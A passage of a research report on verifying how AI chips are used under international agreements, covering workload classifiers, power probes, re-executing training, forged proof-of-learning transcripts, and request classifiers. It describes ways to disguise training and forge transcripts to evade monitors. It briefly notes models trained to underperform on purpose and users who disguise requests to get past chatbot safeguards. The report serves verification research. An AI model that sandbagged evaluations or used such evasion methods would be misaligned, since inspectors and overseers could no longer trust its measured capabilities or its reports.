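Inference for many customers, by contrast, makes the power draw fluctuate without a fixed frequency. Requests arrive at irregular times, and the software adds new ones to the batch and removes finished ones at every step. For each request, the chip first processes the prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then generates the answer piece by piece, which depends more on memory speed.

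Inferring the kind of work from such traces is called workload classification. A classifier has to use changes in the readings over time, because a single reading of how hard a chip is working can't reliably distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and in 101 of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. For example, a language model processing a long prompt can match training's ratio almost exactly.

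In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that classifying workloads by power draw would be difficult if the prover was a state. They thought it would be more feasible if the verifier could temporarily access the operator's code and record examples of known workloads. At the time, no one had systematically tested the method against disguised training. Two studies from 2026 measured the difficulty, one using the chip's own readings and the other using an external probe.

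### Nine counters, once a second

Telemetry is the set of readings a chip reports about itself. Nvidia's GPUs already provide it to data center operators, and collecting it does not measurably slow the chip. Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters once a second: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going to and from the rest of the server.

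The dataset covers 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. It includes 867 training runs, nearly half of them disguised, and 352 inference runs. The other 185 include scientific simulation, video processing, cryptocurrency mining and idle GPUs. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, classified each stretch of telemetry as training or something else. It used 166 features calculated from the stretch, such as average power, the slope of memory use, and how closely the power readings resembled those from a few seconds earlier.

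The forest correctly classified 98.2% of half-minute windows from runs excluded from its training data. It recognized 98.9% of the windows from training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Shortening the window to five seconds barely changed the accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari also left one GPU model out of the training data and tested the forest on that model, where it correctly classified at least 99.4% of ordinary runs. A verifier might therefore not need fresh examples for every new Nvidia chip.

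Accuracy was lower for kinds of disguised training that the classifier had not been trained on. It averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% after including cases in which the evader could study the classifier. Detection in those cases ranged from 43% to 87%. When the disguised job ran on several GPUs at once, the detection rate was at least 99.6%. These results are more encouraging for detecting large training runs than for detecting a small job that adapts an existing model to military data.

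The study covers servers with up to eight GPUs and trained models with up to 70 billion weights. It doesn't cover inference for many simultaneous users, which is the 10,000-chip cluster's main workload. It also leaves out chips from other makers, such as Huawei, which a treaty with China would have to include.

Everything also depends on the counters being honest. A cloud company that monitors its customers can read them itself, but a state that owns the cluster could simply report false numbers. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari state three hardware guarantees that their result needs:

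- The operator can't alter the counters or the path by which the monitoring software reads them.
- The chip signs the readings, so that nobody can substitute or replay them on the way to the verifier.
- The chip proves that the monitoring software, including the classifier, is the agreed version.

The second and third rely on the same kind of signing as code attestation, while the first needs a protected path inside the chip. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power counter against a smart plug on a desktop computer, and under ordinary workloads the two readings rose almost watt for watt. This confirms that the counter is fairly accurate when nobody tampers with it, but an operator could still replace its readings.

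*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for ways to detect GPU use without a trusted chip. The method runs small computations on the GPU and measures how long they take and how quickly the GPU accesses its memory. These timings shift if another job is competing for the same resources. Such measurements can indicate that a GPU is busy, but the paper presents them as a complement to other forms of accountability.

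### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own counters. The coil picks up the magnetic field of the current, which shows how the current varies from moment to moment. A trace that someone can measure from outside is called a side channel. In the intended arrangement, the verifier owns the probe and the operator controls everything on the GPU.

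They recorded 930 five-second traces at about ten million readings a second. The traces covered inference and three forms of training for seventeen openly available language models, along with 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. A classifier first separated AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It sorted traces into these three classes with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Always guessing "training" would be right 55% of the time. The 97% isn't directly comparable with the 98.2% from telemetry, which comes from a choice between two classes, on different hardware and different jobs.

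The probe also doesn't have to be especially fast. Almost all the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and accuracy was still about 95% with 1/256 of the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded another 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. They tested each form of disguise with a classifier that had seen the other three. It detected at least 99% of the disguised training for three forms and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule raised detection of the fourth form to at least 98%. Disguise slowed training by 28–69% on the models for which they measured the slowdown. That delay might matter to a state that needs a result quickly, but not to one that has months to adapt a model.

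The limits are serious. All the traces come from one GPU, and the models have only 4 to 21 billion weights. The inference traces cover only the processing of prompts, not the generation of answers, which is much of what a commercial service does. Each trace contains one workload running in a loop, while a GPU in normal use may switch jobs several times an hour. A verifier would have to install and guard a probe on each monitored GPU. The example cluster would need 10,000 probes and probably a permanent presence on site.

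*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) fills some of these gaps with a different method. Both earlier studies teach a classifier to recognize training. Kimpson records the current only during the work that the operator has declared, here inference and idling, and raises an alarm when the current later departs from those recordings. This suits a declared cluster well, because the operator has already committed to a description of its work and the verifier doesn't need to guess in advance how somebody might cheat.

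In several hours of recordings from a separate test day, which included answer generation, the monitor found all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. But the test again used a single H200, running a very small model of 168 million weights, and the operator did not adapt to the monitor. The result also depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. An inspector would notice that error at once. But if undeclared training had contaminated the reference recordings, the monitor could miss later training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would need to control how the recordings are made.

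### Eighty-eight false flags a day

A false-positive rate of 3.06% sounds low until a verifier applies it around the clock. A day contains 2,880 half-minute windows, and

2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88

so each chip would produce about 88 false flags a day. Ten thousand chips would produce about 880,000. Suppose that ten of the chips really are training in secret. In any half-minute, the classifier would flag nearly all ten, along with about 306 of the honest ones. Only about 3% of the flags would be correct.

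Errors are unlikely to be independent of each other, which limits how much a verifier could reduce false alarms by waiting for several flags in a row. If they were independent, the chance of five in succession would be 0.0306^5, or about 3 in 100 million, and the whole cluster would have fewer than one such false alarm a day. But the 3.06% rate could mean that the classifier gets the same 3% of honest jobs wrong every time, rather than getting every honest job wrong 3% of the time. About 300 chips would then be flagged permanently, and waiting longer would not clear them. The rate also depends on which jobs are tested. Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy on undisguised runs once the classifier had been trained on all nine GPU models. A verifier would need to measure the rate again on the cluster's own mix of customers.

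Kimpson's monitor pools evidence over a few seconds and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows look wrong. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That is a good result for one GPU, but at the same rate 10,000 GPUs would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day. One event is too little data to estimate the rate reliably, but the calculation shows that a per-chip monitor would have to raise far fewer false alarms before inspectors could follow up each one.

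Metering a whole building's power reduces the problem to one decision per site. Kimpson and colleagues developed software that tracks the once-a-second rhythm of training in a data center's power use, even as that rhythm drifts. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the software detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs from five minutes of simulated data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then combined the five-minute windows over a day.

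For each five-minute window, the software calculates p, roughly the share of known inference windows that look at least as much like training. It converts p into a factor,

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the factors together as the day goes on. A window that looks more like training than 99% of inference windows has p = 0.01 and a factor of 5. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 has a factor of about 0.7, which pulls the product down. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would give 5^5 = 3,125, so strong evidence could trigger it within 25 minutes.

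The factors average one when the site runs only inference, so the product has no tendency to grow. A theorem in probability then guarantees that the chance of the product ever passing 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, no matter how long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run. Against the most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues found, it flagged 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. With that disguise, the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

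No one has yet repeated this at a real data center. The simulated inference may be easier or harder to recognize than real inference, and a verifier would need recordings from a period when it knew no training was running. The method detects any regular schedule, so a non-AI program that loops about once a second, or a customer who sends requests in regular batches, could also trigger an alarm. An alarm would justify asking the operator for records, but it would not prove that the site had broken a rule.

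The verifier must also already know that the building contains AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts, which does not stand out from other industrial loads, so finding undeclared clusters requires other methods.

Scher and Thiergart suggest making large training runs impractical at an inference site, so that the verifier has less to infer from the signals. The operator would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Customers' questions and answers would still get through because text is small. Ordinary training across groups would be impractical because the chips must exchange a new set of corrections at every step. For a model with 70 billion weights, one full set at two bytes per weight is 140 gigabytes. Inspectors could check the wiring by looking at it.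 But developers keep finding ways to train with less traffic, and 128 fast chips are enough to adapt many existing models.

### Privacy and purpose

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish compute accounting and workload classification from what they call detailed workload verification, which examines the model or the training data, for example to check whether a dataset contains material useful for building weapons. Only this last check examines content, and the measurements described above are designed to avoid doing so. Rahman and Tajdari chose counters that give no access to weights, training data or program code, because companies and their customers object to monitoring that exposes them. A hospital could let a foreign inspectorate see its GPUs' temperature and power draw without handing over any patient's scan.

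The same choice prevents the classifiers from judging a run's purpose. Suppose the cluster trains one image model on ten million mammograms and another of the same design on ten million satellite photographs of armored vehicles, cropped to the same size. Both runs need the same number of operations and the same sequence of forward passes, backward passes and updates, and the chips exchange the same amount of data. Every classifier described here would correctly label both runs as training, but none has categories for medical or military use.

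A rule about the kind of workload can still support a civilian certificate. If two states agree that a site will only run inference on approved models, an alarm that detects training could reveal an attempt to build or adapt a military model there. But a hospital adapting a model to its own scanners would set off the same alarm, so the rule would also restrict useful civilian work. It also wouldn't stop an air force from sending requests to an approved model, since those are inference too.

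More sensitive instruments might narrow the gap, because the physical traces depend partly on content. On the A100, changing only the values the chip multiplied altered the energy per operation by a factor of nearly two. Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers used side channels to recover model weights and users' text. A probe that could distinguish mammograms from pictures of tanks might therefore also expose patients' data, and the hospital would have as much reason to refuse it as to refuse an inspector who asked to read the files.

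## Checking a declared training run against its records

A verifier can repeat parts of a training run, a method called re-execution, to get evidence of which model the chips trained and what code and data they used. Training is a calculation, so anyone who starts from the same weights and applies the same code to the same data should get nearly the same result. The developer keeps records of the run, the verifier picks parts of it at random, and machines that both sides trust repeat those parts.

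### One run, from commitment to comparison

Suppose a group of hospitals rents 1,000 of the cluster's 10,000 chips for 30 days to train a language model with 70 billion weights on medical and general text. The run takes 100,000 training steps. Every ten steps, the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. These checkpoints divide the run into 10,000 segments.

Before training starts, the developer fixes the code, the settings, the order of the data and the random seed, a number from which the software generates the starting weights. It sends the verifier a hash of each as a commitment, so it can't swap the files later without being found out. During the run, the developer commits to each checkpoint in the same way. Shavit calls the complete set of records a training transcript.

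A transcript could accurately describe a run that took place on other machines while these 1,000 chips did something else. To detect this, Shavit proposes firmware that briefly freezes each chip and hashes the weights in its memory, at random moments so that the operator can't load harmless weights just beforehand. He assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, which would give about 3,000 for this run. Each snapshot covers only the part of the model that the chip holds, but that part has millions of values or more, and another training run would be very unlikely to produce the same ones. The developer has to supply a transcript that leads to each snapshot the verifier asks about.

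Inspectors would also examine a random sample of chips for tampering. Shavit's example sets the threshold at about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, the computation used to train Google's PaLM model. Examining roughly 3,000 of 100,000 chips each year would then give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of at least twice that size.

After the run, the verifier names the segments it wants to check. The checks run on a trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides accept and that is not connected to outside networks. To check segment 4,217, for example, the developer loads its starting checkpoint, its ten batches of data and the code. The cluster confirms that every file matches its hash, reruns the ten steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The verifier learns only whether the segment passed. The cluster can also run agreed tests on the finished model.

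The last step is to compare the transcript with the chips' capacity, because accurate records can still leave out work. Over 30 days, the 1,000 chips would perform about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% of their peak speed. The verifier can calculate how many operations the declared run needed from the size of the model and the amount of data. If the total is only 7.8 × 10^23, either the chips ran at 30% of their peak or a quarter of the expected computation went to something else. Timing the declared code on the trusted cluster can help distinguish these explanations, unless the developer deliberately wrote slow code to make room for a second job. The verifier would therefore need to estimate how fast an efficient version could run, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved research problems.

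Shavit also knew of no straightforward way for firmware to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. He would therefore exempt some chips from logging, which would leave their computing time unaccounted for. Classifiers that identify workloads from power use might now reduce the number of exemptions.

### How many segments to check

If a share f of the segments is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

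P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 1% and k = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The formula doesn't include the total number of segments, so the same 300 checks give the same assurance for a run ten times as long, provided the total is much larger than k.

| Segments checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
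| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | 26% |

In the hospitals' run, 300 segments amount to 3% of the training, or 21,600 chip-hours. A trusted cluster of 100 equally fast chips would need nine days to repeat them. Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for each check but require more storage. The 10,000 checkpoints take up 1.4 petabytes at two bytes per weight. They would take up several times that if the developer also stored the running averages that most training methods use to adjust the weights. Saving a checkpoint after every step would cut the checking to 0.3% of the training but multiply the storage by ten.

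The last column of the table matters most for a civilian certificate. If one segment in 10,000 is false (0.01%), 300 checks would find it only 3% of the time. That segment would contain 72 chip-hours of training, which may be enough to adapt an existing model to a narrow military task. The verifier could always check the final segments, where weapons data is likely to have the most effect, but a developer who knew this would put the data in earlier segments.

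The formula also assumes that a check always recognizes a false segment. Researchers have spent several years trying to make that assumption true.

### Forged transcripts

Re-running segments of training began as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and Yaghini (2021) proposed that a developer keep checkpoints and data as proof that it had trained the model. They argued from analysis and experiments that forging such a proof would take at least as much computation as the training itself.

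Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less computation. In one, the forger places fake checkpoints along a straight line between an invented starting point and the finished weights, so close together that neighbors differ by less than the error the verifier tolerates. The forger then alters the data so that training on it barely moves the weights, and each segment passes. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a verifier could stop this attack by checking shorter segments with a smaller tolerance. But it also introduced forgeries that worked under many different settings and took a fraction of the computation.

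The original method was weak partly because the verifier checked the largest changes in the weights, expecting forgeries to contain unusually large jumps. A forger could therefore steer the verifier toward segments that would pass. The forger can't do this if the verifier selects segments at random after the developer has committed to the records. Fang and colleagues considered commitments promising but concluded that nobody could prove the method secure without a better theory of how training works.

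A state would be harder to stop from forging a training transcript than someone who has stolen a model. Shavit points out that the state knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original cost of training to invent a false one. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents two defenses against such a prover. The first fixes the random seed and the data order in advance, so the developer can't choose a convenient starting point or arrange the data to reach a chosen result.

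The second uses the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just learned from. For a single example, the measure is

M = (average error on unseen examples) − (error on this example)

M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the example, then gradually falls. If the developer claims to have used a batch of medical articles but used something else, M does not jump for those articles. Choi and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 and in Pythia models. It was clearer in a Pythia model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. The verifier can test a few examples from every segment without repeating the training, which can add as little as 1.3% to the original computation.

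These tests caught all the attacks then known from the proof-of-learning literature. But they have no proof of security, and Choi and colleagues say that an efficient check is almost certain to miss a change to only a few examples. The method is therefore better at showing that a model learned mostly from medical text than at showing that it learned nothing about air defenses. Choi and colleagues also assume that the verifier is allowed to handle the data and weights, and they leave the problem of keeping these secret to others.

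Reinforcement learning creates another difficulty. The model learns partly from its own attempts at a task, so the developer can't commit to the data before the run. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend his scheme to this case. The developer could commit to each batch as the model produces it, but would then have more freedom to choose the data during training.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

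Even an honest transcript may fail an exact comparison, because computers round the result of each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A GPU splits each large sum among many small units, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of examples it handles at once.

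The differences are tiny at first. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Changing the batch size shifted individual values by up to about 10^-7 in a 32-bit format and 10^-4 in a 16-bit format. Repeated runs under the same conditions gave identical results. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can accumulate until two runs end with noticeably different weights.

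The simplest response is to accept a near match. Let W₀ be the recorded weights at the start of a segment, W₁ the recorded weights at the end and W₁′ the weights from re-execution. A version of the test that Choi and colleagues use accepts the segment if

|W₁′ − W₁| / average( |W₁′ − W₀|, |W₁ − W₀| ) < ε

The numerator is the difference between the two results, the denominator is how far the weights moved during the segment, and ε is the tolerance. If ε is too small, honest developers fail the check, and if it is too large, forgeries like the one with checkpoints along a straight line can pass.

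Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, eliminated the disagreement between chips for small models. The trainer calculates with more digits than the finished model needs and rounds regularly, which removes most of the differences. Two chips occasionally produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so the trainer records which way it rounded in doubtful cases and the auditor copies those decisions. This produced identical weights on three types of Nvidia GPU for an image model with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

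Exact agreement makes it much easier to locate a false step. Srivastava and colleagues combine the checkpoint hashes in pairs, and repeat this with the results until a single hash represents the whole run. If the auditor's final hash differs from the trainer's, the two compare hashes further down this tree, halving the range each time. With 10,000 checkpoints, they would need about 14 rounds to find the first disagreement. A judge then has to repeat only that part of the run. The original proof-of-learning scheme would need over 140 times as much storage to achieve a low error rate, because it would have to compare full weights at every step. But the auditor in Srivastava and colleagues' scheme has to repeat the entire run, and the hospitals' model is about 600 times larger than the larger model they tested.

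### The cost of exact repetition

Software can also force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, but this may slow honest work. One published set of programs that made results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20%. On the example cluster, that would be like losing 2,000 chips, so an operator with paying customers would have good reason to object.

Cankaya (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that operators can usually keep their ordinary software and record the conditions it ran under. Cankaya repeated inference jobs with two widely used programs and got identical bits whenever the conditions were the same, including on two A100s from different cloud companies. The results varied only for some models with compressed integer weights, because the software added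 partial results in whatever order they arrived. A different routine for the same kind of compression avoided the problem.

For exact repetition, the operator has to record five things:

- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how the chips divided the model among themselves;
- the software versions;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

Normally, only the batch size changes while the service is running, so the operator records one whole number per pass. If the software mixes requests at different stages of processing, the operator must also record their lengths and stages. Keeping these records is a very small burden compared with a 20% loss of throughput.

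The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary CPUs that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. In one test, on a text of 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the GPU. The model was small, with four billion weights, and the program doesn't yet cover the design that most leading models use, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

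Exact matching can also expose undeclared work. If an operator adds a secret request to a batch of declared hospital requests, the larger batch may change the rounding in the hospital's answers. But Cankaya found that batch size stopped affecting the results of prompt processing for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so a secret request could leave no numerical trace in that step.

This answer to the objection has less experimental support for training. Cankaya tested only inference, and some common training routines add results in the order they arrive, which can vary between runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek uses fixed-order alternatives for its V4 models and reports minimal overhead, which suggests that the overhead may be modest for a developer who designs the software to use a fixed order.

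### Evidence from outside the chips

Firmware snapshots depend on chips that the prover owns. Baker and colleagues describe two layers of verification that use separate devices and could be added to existing chips. In one, network taps intercept data passing between chips, and a trusted system checks whether the traffic fits the declared work. In the other, a trusted cluster re-runs parts of the declared work while analog sensors, such as power meters, estimate the total computing that the records must account for.

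Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own. Together they would force a cheater to invent records that match the results of re-execution, the intercepted traffic and the measured power. A secret job that exchanged little data might get past the taps but would still use electricity, and one small enough to hide in the uncertainty of a power reading could still leave unexplained traffic. Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around these devices until much more research is done. The strongest taps also need new hardware beside the AI chips.

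*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2026), gives a more detailed plan. Cankaya assumes that neither state will trust the other's processors, and that no AI chip or general-purpose processor will satisfy both. The plan therefore uses simple optical parts that both sides can inspect, and each side checks the other's devices. Cankaya also thinks that total computation, or the split between training and inference, reveals too little, so the system captures evidence of each workload.

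The hospital manager's request for a nursing schedule reaches a group of a few hundred chips through an optical fiber, which should be their only connection to the outside. A network tap copies all traffic on the fiber, including the request and the answer, and computes hashes of it. The tap sends only these hashes out of the data center. A splitter delivers them to both the verifier and the operator, so the operator can recompute them and confirm that the verifier's tap is not leaking patient data. The operator keeps the original data and a list matching the hashes to requests.

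The verifier can challenge a random selection of hashes at any later time. The operator then feeds the matching data into an isolated auditing room inside the data center. The room holds at least three small clusters, all from different suppliers, with one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the hashes and repeats the computation, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. The heavy arithmetic can run on untrusted AI chips, because a simpler device keeps the operator's claimed answer from them, so a compromised chip can't copy it and has to do the calculation.

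If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it has failed the challenge. A computation that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, since the cause could be a false record, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cankaya wants the two states to settle beforehand how they will investigate such cases, because frequent false accusations could destroy the agreement and accepting excuses too easily would weaken deterrence.

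Taps can't detect information that bypasses the fiber. An operator might send results out as radio signals or through the power lines, so the plan adds filters, sensors and jamming. Cankaya also suggests filling the chips' memory with random data and requiring the chips to return randomly chosen pieces of it within a deadline. A chip whose memory held a secret model would have no room for all the data, so it would answer too slowly. Wiping the working memory of a whole group this way would take tens of minutes.

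Training is harder to monitor than inference. A run on 1,000 chips would span several groups, so either the boundary must enclose all of them or the taps must handle the very fast links between chips. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the light on these links without disturbing the signal.

### Sampling inference, and what has been built

The sampling formula also applies to inference, with requests in place of training segments. Cankaya calculates that checking a sample of 3,200 requests would give a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports 0.1% of all requests. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, rerunning 3,200 average requests a day would in theory take about three modern server CPUs. Imitating the GPU's rounding would raise that to at least 30. Much longer texts and more checks could raise the number into the thousands, which would still be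 a small expense compared with a cluster of 10,000 AI chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it, might eventually replace the auditing room. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests were misreported. But the system uses whole-number arithmetic, so it doesn't reproduce the GPU's rounding exactly. Proofs of training are much further behind. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that needed 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 inputs.

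Nobody has built the complete low-trust system. Cankaya presents the design as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes. Some parts have commercial precedents, such as the 60 devices that the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses to copy and time its network traffic. The draft aims to keep the cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's price, and ideally below 1%, but the bit-exact inference tests don't measure the cost of taps, guards or shielding.

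### The right model for the wrong customer

If the hospitals' run passes, the rival has good evidence that the declared code and data produced this model, apart from small changes that sampling could miss. If the rule bars a large body of material, such as an archive of military radar recordings, the verifier can have the trusted cluster search the committed data for it. A matching hash links the model on the inference servers to that training history.

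The transcript ends with training, so it is the same whether the model is later used to schedule nurses or air strikes. Rerunning a request would confirm only that the declared model received that input and produced that output. A person or program would have to read the request to find out whether it was military.

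## Judging purpose from models, data and usage logs

If every check described so far works, the verifier knows that it has the true model, its true training data and a complete log of the requests the 10,000-chip cluster answered. It can't read any of these, but it can send agreed programs into the isolated auditing room and get back short results, such as "pass" or "fail".

The programs could examine a model's training data, its capabilities and the requests people send it. Any of the three could expose a model built for a weapon. These checks are much less useful for the general-purpose models that most customers want.

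### What the training data reveals

Some data has almost no civilian use. Recordings from missile guidance sensors, or thousands of satellite images labeled with types of armored vehicle, would be strong evidence that a developer was working for a military. A program in the auditing room could sort the training files by subject and report how much data is in each category. AI companies already classify and filter their training data, for instance to remove child abuse material, but outsiders don't usually verify the filtering, as Scher points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

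EdgeRunner 20B, a language model for soldiers, is an example of what such a program would have to find. The company EdgeRunner AI took a general model that OpenAI had released to the public and trained it further on 1.6 million records derived from military documents and websites. The paper *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the records were made. One language model summarized each document, another used the summary to write questions and answers about each part of the text, and a third corrected or discarded the poor ones. A verifier who searched for exact copies of army manuals could miss these records because they are paraphrases, so the search program would have to recognize their subject.

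The amount of military data can also be tiny compared with the rest. If each record were 500 tokens long, the whole set would contain 800 million tokens. The hospitals' 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example would train on roughly two trillion, so adding the military records would increase its data by 0.04%. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so one pass of a 20-billion-weight model over the records would need

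6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^8) ≈ 10^20 FLOP

One chip in the example cluster would finish this in under three days. A verifier who can scan all the data would still find the records if the program can detect them.

Classified images are harder to search for. A program can find an image by matching it against a copy or by learning from similar examples, but the verifier doesn't have the prover's secret images, and the prover doesn't want to supply them. The verifier could train the program on its own military images instead, but this would rely on the prover's sensors producing similar images.

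A search that finds no military data provides weaker evidence than one that finds some. Scher and Thiergart warn that an advanced model may acquire knowledge that its developers deliberately left out of the training data. Negotiators would also have to define the forbidden knowledge before training began, and a detailed definition could spread some of it. A model can also learn from ordinary text much of what a military staff needs it to do, such as summarizing reports and comparing plans.

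### Testing what the model can do

A verifier could instead test the model on military subjects. The US Army has already built software for this, called MilBench, which tests a model's knowledge of the Army with tasks derived from Army doctrine and assessments. Ruiz and Sell developed it while adapting three generations of language models to Army work (*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, 2024). If only military models did well on such a test, a high score would be good evidence of a military purpose.

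But a commercial model can do about as well as a specialized one. FitzGerald and colleagues compared the specialized model EdgeRunner 20B with GPT-5, which OpenAI sells to the general public, on four tests: infantry work, battlefield medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. They ran each test at three levels of reasoning effort. Seven of the twelve comparisons showed no statistically significant difference. Of the other five, EdgeRunner scored higher in three and GPT-5 in two.

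The evidence is limited because the company wrote the tests, keeps them secret for national security reasons and has an interest in the result. The cyber test also has only 142 questions, so a tie there may just mean that the test was too short to detect a difference. The general knowledge test is more informative because it has 5,000 questions, drawn in roughly equal parts from publications of the Army, the Joint Staff, the Defense Department and the logistics services. On that test, EdgeRunner made about 5% fewer errors than GPT-5 at medium effort and about 5% more at low effort. These gaps are too small for a verifier to tell from the scores which model was built for soldiers.

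General tests would not identify the military model either. FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner with the public model it came from on six common tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. In 17 of 18 comparisons, EdgeRunner did not score significantly worse.

A low score on a military exam would be hard to interpret. The testers may not know how to get the best performance out of the model, or, as Scher and Thiergart note, the developer may have trained it to do badly on purpose. Scher considers it infeasible at present to establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Tests are therefore much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, and a civilian certificate would need evidence that the model lacks military abilities.

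Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model with modest abilities can become much more capable when its operator connects it to tools and gives it a lasting memory. A verifier would therefore have to test the complete system, and retest it whenever the operator changed the software around the model.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how to translate the inner workings of models into concepts that people can understand. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), its methods don't yet give conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept. Better methods might solve the problem of models that underperform on purpose. But even a complete account of a model's abilities wouldn't tell a verifier how the model will be used. It could establish that the model can plan a supply route, for example, but not whether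 the supplies will be civilian or military.

### How companies and inspectors could classify requests

Requests give the verifier the most direct evidence of purpose, since people often write down what they want and why. A prompt may mention a children's ward or an artillery battalion.

According to Scher, many companies that serve AI models already run classifiers on their inference workloads to detect prohibited uses. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that reads a request or an answer and assigns it to a category. Scher was considering a ban on certain AI research and thought companies could add that research to their prohibited categories with little difficulty. Proving to outside inspectors that the classifier had covered every request would be much harder.

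Ansari's survey of twenty ways to monitor, verify and control inference, based on evidence from four commercial providers, has similar findings. The basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, although a second person independently rated seven of the twenty and gave five of them the same rating.

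A technology "in commercial use" may still be inaccurate. Ansari's rating concerns whether the technology is available, and Scher gives no error rates for the companies' classifiers. An error rate measured on ordinary misuse would also be a poor guide to how well a classifier detects military use. A company can prohibit instructions for making a nerve agent no matter who asks, so its staff can check the classifier by reading a sample of requests. To measure how well a classifier detects military purpose, they would need to know the true purpose of each request in the sample, and the text of many requests doesn't reveal it.

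Scher and Thiergart outline how two rival states could use such a classifier. The verifier's side builds it, and the prover runs it on every request and answer. The prover can't see how the classifier works or its individual results, since that would let the prover practice evading it. To protect customers, the classifier can send back only a tiny amount of information, such as "permitted" or "not permitted". A multinational committee could then examine rejected requests on computers with no outside connection. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could develop this in one or two years and that it would add less than 10% to the cost of inference.

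The prover would have to accept a foreign program that it can't inspect and that reads everything its hospitals and banks type. The narrow output channel limits what the program could leak, but the committee would still read some requests in full. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs. Users can also disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one. Scher compares this to the tricks people use to get past the safeguards on today's chatbots.

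### Parcels, exploits and supply trucks

If a drone is built to fly to a set of coordinates, hover and open a latch, its model, training data, test results and usage log would be the same whether the latch held a parcel or a bomb. The model takes in camera images and position readings and sends commands to the motors and the latch. Its training data would consist of flights over streets and fields. A capability test would measure how accurately it reaches a point in strong wind, and the log would list coordinates and times.

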